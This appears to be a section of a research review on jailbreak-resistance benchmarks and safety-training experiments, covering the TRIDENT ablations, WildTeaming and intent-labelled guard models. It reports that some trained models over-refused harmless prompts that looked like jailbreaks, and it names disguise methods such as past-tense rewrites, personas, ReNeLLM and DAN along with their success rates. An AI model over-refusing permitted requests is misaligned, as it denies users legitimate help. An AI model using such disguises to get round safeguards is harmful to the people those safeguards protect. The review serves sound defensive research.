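Test designers can also avoid much of the ambiguity by choosing requests with few legitimate uses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes two such sets, which FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, uses to test the safeguards of leading models. Each has 180 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

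The DeepHarm set contains technical requests that are dangerous in themselves, even without a stated harmful aim. The Propensity set contains requests that are less technical but explicit about their harmful intent. Timm and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about how to get a gun to shoot into a crowd. Without the stated aim, it becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun, so it doesn't qualify for DeepHarm. The phishing email wouldn't qualify either, because security trainers have a legitimate use for it.

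Even with this criterion, experts didn't always agree. Two specialists rated each DeepHarm request on whether it was technically sound, how harmful it was beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether a user could make it sound benign without changing its content. Their ratings partly disagreed for chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures can overlap with industrial or educational ones. Timm and colleagues revised requests that didn't meet these standards. To limit the effect of any remaining doubtful cases, they count a jailbreak only if it also works on Propensity. They didn't ask specialists to review Propensity because its harmfulness is more obvious.

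The two sets contain different requests and differ in technical detail, so a gap between their success rates would not show the effect of stating a harmful aim. Measuring that effect would require the same requests with and without the aim.

Neither set includes legitimate requests on the same topics, because the leaderboard tests resistance to jailbreaks. A model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score on the chemical requests in both sets, and adding more harmful topics, intents or attack styles would not reveal this over-refusal. A crossed design would not reveal it either if all its seed requests are harmful. MMJailBench can show which framings get a model to help with fraud, but not whether the model would also refuse to help a bank employee recognise it.

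## Safety-training experiments that change one kind of variety

Developers collect varied prompts partly because they hope that training on them will make a model safer. To test whether one kind of variety helps by itself, researchers can train copies of a model on prompt sets that differ only in that respect. In the published experiments, the sets usually differ in other ways too.

### TRIDENT against six older datasets

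Wu and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had no safety training. They trained one copy on TRIDENT-Edge, whose requests are disguised, and one on each of the six older datasets in their audit. Each copy's training set contained 3,000 harmful prompts paired with responses.

The table shows attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, on five tests from other sources. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, and SC-Safety is a test in Chinese. The researchers disguised the XSTest prompts by rewriting them in the past tense, and the AdvBench prompts by adding personas. The last column is the average of the five rates.

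| Training data | HarmBench | XSTest (disguised) | AdvBench (disguised) | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| WildChat | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| AttaQ | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
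| AART | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| WildBreak | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

TRIDENT-Edge has the lowest average, although another dataset did better on three of the five tests. The paper reports a 20% lower attack success rate than the best older dataset and a lower average harm score, by 14.29% according to the abstract and 13.89% according to the main text. The 20% must be a relative reduction, because WildBreak's highest rate in the table is 0.14.

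Among the older datasets, those with a wider range of intents did not produce safer models. WildChat and HH-RLHF had the highest intent entropy in the audit but produced the two least safe models, while AttaQ had the lowest entropy and produced a safer model than either. The number of tactic labels per prompt is a better guide to safety. Ranking the six datasets by that number gives the same order as ranking them by average success rate, except that AART moves from fourth place to second.

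Six datasets are too few to establish a pattern, though, and they also differ in their responses. HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF came with their own responses, while the researchers generated new refusals for the other four. Response quality can matter a great deal. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, adding HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF and DAN data to a model's training raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 59.1% to 66.0%. The WildTeaming researchers suspect that the first two datasets made poor training examples because the "preferred" response in each pair only had to be better than the other.

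### Less varied wording

Wu and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient and measure the effect. To test variety of wording, they made two less varied versions of TRIDENT-Core, the dataset of undisguised requests. In one, a language model rewrote the requests in simpler vocabulary. The other contained only requests with high Self-BLEU, meaning they shared many phrases. Each version had 3,000 prompts, as did the sample of TRIDENT-Core used for comparison.

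| Training data | HarmBench | XSTest | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Simpler wording | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Repetitive wording | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

TRIDENT-Core gave the lowest rate on all five of these tests and on two that the researchers assembled, one from four of the older datasets and one from TRIDENT-Core. The test built from TRIDENT-Core favours it because the prompts resemble the training data.

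Selecting the repetitive set for high Self-BLEU may have removed topics and intents as well as varied wording, because prompts that share phrases often share a subject. The simplified set is a cleaner comparison because it keeps the same requests, although simpler vocabulary can make a request vaguer. Sorting both sets by the audit's 100 categories would show whether the range of requests had changed.

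The results are also hard to reconcile with the comparison of whole datasets. On HarmBench, TRIDENT-Core's rate of 0.13 is worse than every older dataset's, including AttaQ's 0.01. Training on simplified prompts appears not to have helped on HarmBench. The untrained model has the same scores on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SC-Safety in both experiments, so the tests were probably the same. Either the training differed in some other way, or TRIDENT-Core's advantages in wording and intent matter less than some other property of the older datasets.

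### Two hazard domains or fourteen

The ablation for "malicious intent" varied topic. One training set covered only the first two of Llama Guard's 14 hazard domains, violent and non-violent crimes, and the other covered all 14. Wu and colleagues then attacked the trained models with TRIDENT-Core prompts from each domain. Both sets made the model safer. The model trained on two domains was somewhat safer in those two than the model trained on all 14, but less safe in the others.

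That would be expected if the sets were equally large, because a two-domain set would have about seven times as many prompts per domain as a set spread evenly over 14 domains. The narrower set could be better for a bank worried mainly about fraud, but a general-purpose chatbot would need the wider one.

The experiment probably understates how much training on only a few domains limits transfer to others, because violent and non-violent crimes are unusually broad domains. Together they cover 23 of the audit's narrower categories, from kidnapping to insider trading. When the researchers mapped the embeddings of TRIDENT-Core's prompts, these two domains spread across the whole map, while the other 12 formed separate clusters. Training only on prompts about elections and defamation might transfer much less well.

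Wu and colleagues used only prompts of 20 to 50 tokens to keep vocabulary constant. This controls length, but prompts about 14 subjects will usually contain a wider range of words than equally long prompts about two. Some of the benefit in the other domains could therefore come from familiar vocabulary. The same generator also produced both the training and test prompts, so the experiment can't show whether training on more domains helps with requests that people write.

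The ablation did not test the number of intents within each domain, so a developer could not use it to choose between 1,000 different frauds and 1,000 paraphrases of ten frauds.

### One disguise or a mixture

For attack style, the researchers made three sets from the same TRIDENT-Core requests. They disguised every request in the first set by putting it in the past tense, and every request in the second with ReNeLLM, a method that combines paraphrasing, changes of structure and misspellings. For the third, they used the versions in TRIDENT-Edge, which draws on six methods. JailbreakV, in the last column, is another collection of jailbreak prompts.

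| Training disguise | HarmBench | XSTest (past tense) | AdvBench (personas) | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety | DAN | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Past tense | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Mixture | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

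This is the best controlled of the three ablations because the requests stay the same. The mixture did best on every test except SC-Safety, where ReNeLLM tied with it at 0.08. Its largest lead was on AdvBench, where the single disguises gave 0.49 and 0.36 and the mixture gave 0.09. But the AdvBench prompts used personas, which only the mixture included. The result is therefore good evidence that a model resists a disguise better after seeing it in training, though it doesn't show that training on varied disguises protects against unfamiliar ones. The much smaller gaps on DAN and JailbreakV are more relevant to that question because those prompts came from other sources.

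The XSTest result suggests another explanation for the mixture's success. The XSTest prompts were in the past tense, so the model trained only on past-tense requests should have had an advantage. But attacks succeeded against it at a rate of 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the model trained on the mixture, which had fewer past-tense examples.

The mixture may have worked better because its attacks were stronger. TRIDENT-Edge keeps a disguised prompt only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B's safeguards, and the paper describes no such filter for the single-disguise sets. When Wu and colleagues used the prompts to attack Llama-3.0-8B in a separate experiment, each of the six methods alone succeeded 27% to 42% of the time, while TRIDENT-Edge succeeded 81% of the time. A random mixture of the six would succeed between 27% and 42% of the time, so most of the difference probably comes from the filter. Applying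 the same filter to the single-disguise sets would separate the effect of variety from that of strength.

None of the ablation tables shows how much the results vary between training runs. The mixture's scores in the ablation are identical to TRIDENT-Edge's scores in the comparison of whole datasets, which suggests that both sets of scores come from the same trained model. The results are fairly consistent in direction across tests, but seven tests of one model can't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking.

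The researchers repeated the comparison of WildBreak and TRIDENT-Edge on other models. On AdvBench, the attack success rate for Gemma-7B was 0.31 with TRIDENT-Edge and 0.71 with WildBreak, while for Mistral-7B it was 0.26 and 0.35. The size of the benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

### Plain and disguised, harmful and harmless

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports a larger experiment that varied whether training prompts were plain or disguised and whether they were harmful or harmless. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 300,000 general instructions, with refusals removed, plus different parts of the paper's WildJailbreak dataset. The full mixture had 50,000 examples of each of the four kinds of prompt. The disguised harmful prompts are rewritten versions of the plain harmful ones and have the same refusals, so the two sets differ mainly in attack style.

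The table's first three numeric columns are attack success rates, and the last is the share of disguised but harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Safety examples | HarmBench (plain) | DAN | WildJailbreak (disguised) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
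| Disguised, harmful | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Both styles, harmful | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain examples taught the model to refuse plain requests but did little to make it refuse disguised ones. Training on disguised examples almost eliminated successful attacks from WildJailbreak, but a fifth of HarmBench's plain requests still succeeded. In this experiment, then, training only on elaborate jailbreaks did not make the model reliably refuse simple requests.

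Harmless examples were just as important. Without them, the models trained on disguised prompts refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, presumably because they had learned to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. Dataset D would have encouraged this shortcut. Adding harmless disguised prompts reduced these refusals to 2.8% and also lowered the success rate of DAN attacks from 44.3% to 16.0%, possibly because a model has to attend to the underlying request to tell harmful disguised prompts from harmless ones.

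The number of examples may explain part of this improvement. If the researchers used 50,000 of each kind throughout, the models also trained on harmless prompts had twice as many safety examples. The number mattered in their other experiments, where as few as 2,000 safety examples produced a marked improvement, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general ones, to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time. However, the number of examples is unlikely to explain the contrast between plain and disguised training, because each kind helped most with prompts of the same kind.

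The WildJailbreak test also overstates how well the training would work against new attacks. Its requests come from HarmBench and don't overlap with the training requests, but its disguises use the same 500 groups of tactics as the training data. DAN is a more independent test, and 14% of its attacks still succeeded against the model trained on all four kinds.

Results from Wu and colleagues in 2025 agree only partly with this experiment. Of the six older datasets, WildBreak, their sample of WildJailbreak, produced the safest model. But on HarmBench's plain requests, the attack success rate was 0.02 after training on their disguised prompts (TRIDENT-Edge) and 0.13 after training on their plain ones (TRIDENT-Core), the opposite of the 2024 result. The experiments used different models, refusals and numbers of examples, and only the 2024 one mixed in general instructions, so it remains unclear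 whether disguised examples alone can teach a model to refuse plain requests.

### Training with stated intents

*Paved with True Intents*, published in June 2026, tests whether guard models improve when they learn to state the user's intent. The researchers trained three classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, then chose 1,275 English prompts from the rest that these classifiers were unsure about. About 70% of the chosen prompts were adversarial. For each prompt, annotators wrote one sentence about what the user wanted to obtain and judged whether the prompt was harmful. The instructions told them to leave out the jailbreak technique and not to guess at motives beyond the text, so the descriptions come close to covering intent alone, without attack style or purpose.

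The researchers measured guard models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. On two validation sets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.750 when trained to write a prompt's intent before its label, and 0.668 when trained to give only the label. Part of that gap existed before any training, since asking the untrained model to write the intent first raised its score from 0.631 to 0.670.

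They also used reinforcement learning to train guard models that all had to write out an intent, but only some were rewarded for matching the human description of that intent. The reward raised average F1 on five outside benchmarks from 0.818 to 0.836. The gains were largest on XSTest (0.904 to 0.958) and on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations (0.685 to 0.743), while scores on the other three changed little or fell. The 95% intervals for the two averages overlap slightly, and they account for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs.

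A third experiment separates the value of the intents from that of better labels. The human annotators disagreed with the dataset's original labels on about 28% of the prompts. When a smaller model learned from a larger model's reasoning, replacing the original labels with the annotators' labels raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the written intents raised it further to 0.822. The intents account for about half of the total gain.

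Another result shows why repeated runs matter. The researchers trained a model to prefer the human description to mistaken intents it had produced itself. The run they selected with the validation sets scored 0.812, up from 0.792 before this training. Across ten sets of mistaken intents, however, the average was 0.795, with a standard deviation of 0.010. A related version averaged 0.786, slightly worse than no preference training. Scores from single runs, like those in TRIDENT's ablations, could also be high or low by chance.

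These experiments suggest that labeling intent is useful. In the errors the researchers examined, a guard model often missed a harmful request because it gave the cover story as the intent, confusing attack style with intent. But the number and range of intents in the training data stayed the same, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether more varied intents would help. Training one model on 1,000 annotated prompts with 1,000 intents and another on 1,000 annotated prompts with 100 intents would test that.

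### Training on RedTopic's prompts

Ding and colleagues used prompts from RedTopic to train a small GPT-2 model to refuse. A third of the training data was attacks paired with refusals, and the rest was ordinary instructions. They compared this model with one trained on prompts from DiveR-CT, an earlier generator that rewards varied wording but not varied topics. On two sets of harmful prompts, AART and SAP, the RedTopic model refused 25% more often on average.

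The two generators have similar scores for diversity of wording but very different scores for diversity of topic. Against GPT-4o, for example, DiveR-CT scored 22.83 for token diversity and 1.69 for topic diversity, while RedTopic scored 21.91 and 13.89. Varied topics are therefore a plausible reason for the improvement, but the generators also differ in style. RedTopic builds its attacks around everyday situations from Reddit posts, which may make the attacks more like the test prompts.

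AART isn't an ideal test of broad topic coverage either, because most of its prompts concern violence. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so they can't be used to measure how often a model refuses harmless ones. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far smaller than current chatbots, so the gain may differ in size for them.

A closer comparison could use two existing versions of DiveR-CT. The second version has an added reward for topic diversity, which raised the topic score from 1.69 to 4.81 but lowered the attack success rate from 79.9% to 48.1%. Training a separate model on prompts from each version would keep most of the generator the same, but the two training sets would need attacks of similar strength.

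### An experiment that varies all three

None of these four papers varies topic, intent and attack style independently in training sets of the same size. An experiment could do so by using 4 or 16 topics, 4 or 16 intents within each topic, and 4 or 16 attack styles. That would require eight training sets, each with 4,096 harmful prompts. The widest set would contain 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, with one prompt for each. The narrowest would contain 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, with 64 paraphrases for each.

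Two of the sets would have the same number of styles and 64 intents each, but one would cover 4 topics and the other 16. Comparing them would show whether the number of topics matters when the number of intents is constant, which TRIDENT's ablation couldn't show.

Wording can't stay completely constant in this design, because a set with fewer combinations needs more paraphrases to reach the same size. Every set has 12 bits of entropy, so by the chain rule any bits that don't come from topic, intent or style come from paraphrasing. The researchers could use one paraphrasing model throughout and report Self-BLEU for each set to show how much the wording differed.

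All eight sets would also need refusals from the same source, attacks of similar strength, and an equal number of harmless prompts on the same topics and in the same styles. Someone would have to check that the disguised versions still ask for the same thing as the seed request.

The tests would use topics, intents and styles that are missing from training:

| Test requests | Styles seen in training | New styles |
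|---|---|---|
| Intents seen in training | Can the model refuse new wordings of familiar requests? | Does varied style help with unfamiliar disguises? |
| New intents, familiar topics | Do varied intents help with other requests on the same topic? | Do the benefits for intent and style combine? |
| New topics | Does breadth of topic help with unfamiliar hazards? | How well does training transfer when everything is new? |

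A new topic always brings new intents, so the effect of an unfamiliar topic is the difference between the second and third rows, not between the first and third. To test unfamiliar styles, the researchers should hold out whole families of styles from training. A fourth cipher is hardly a new style if training includes three others, but it would be if training included no encodings.

The 4 topics, intents and styles in the narrower sets should change from run to run, or the result could depend on an unusually broad choice such as TRIDENT's two crime domains. Running each set five times would mean training 40 models, each on about as many harmful prompts as Wu and colleagues used. The researchers should repeat the experiment on at least one other model, because TRIDENT-Edge's advantage differed so much between Gemma and Mistral.
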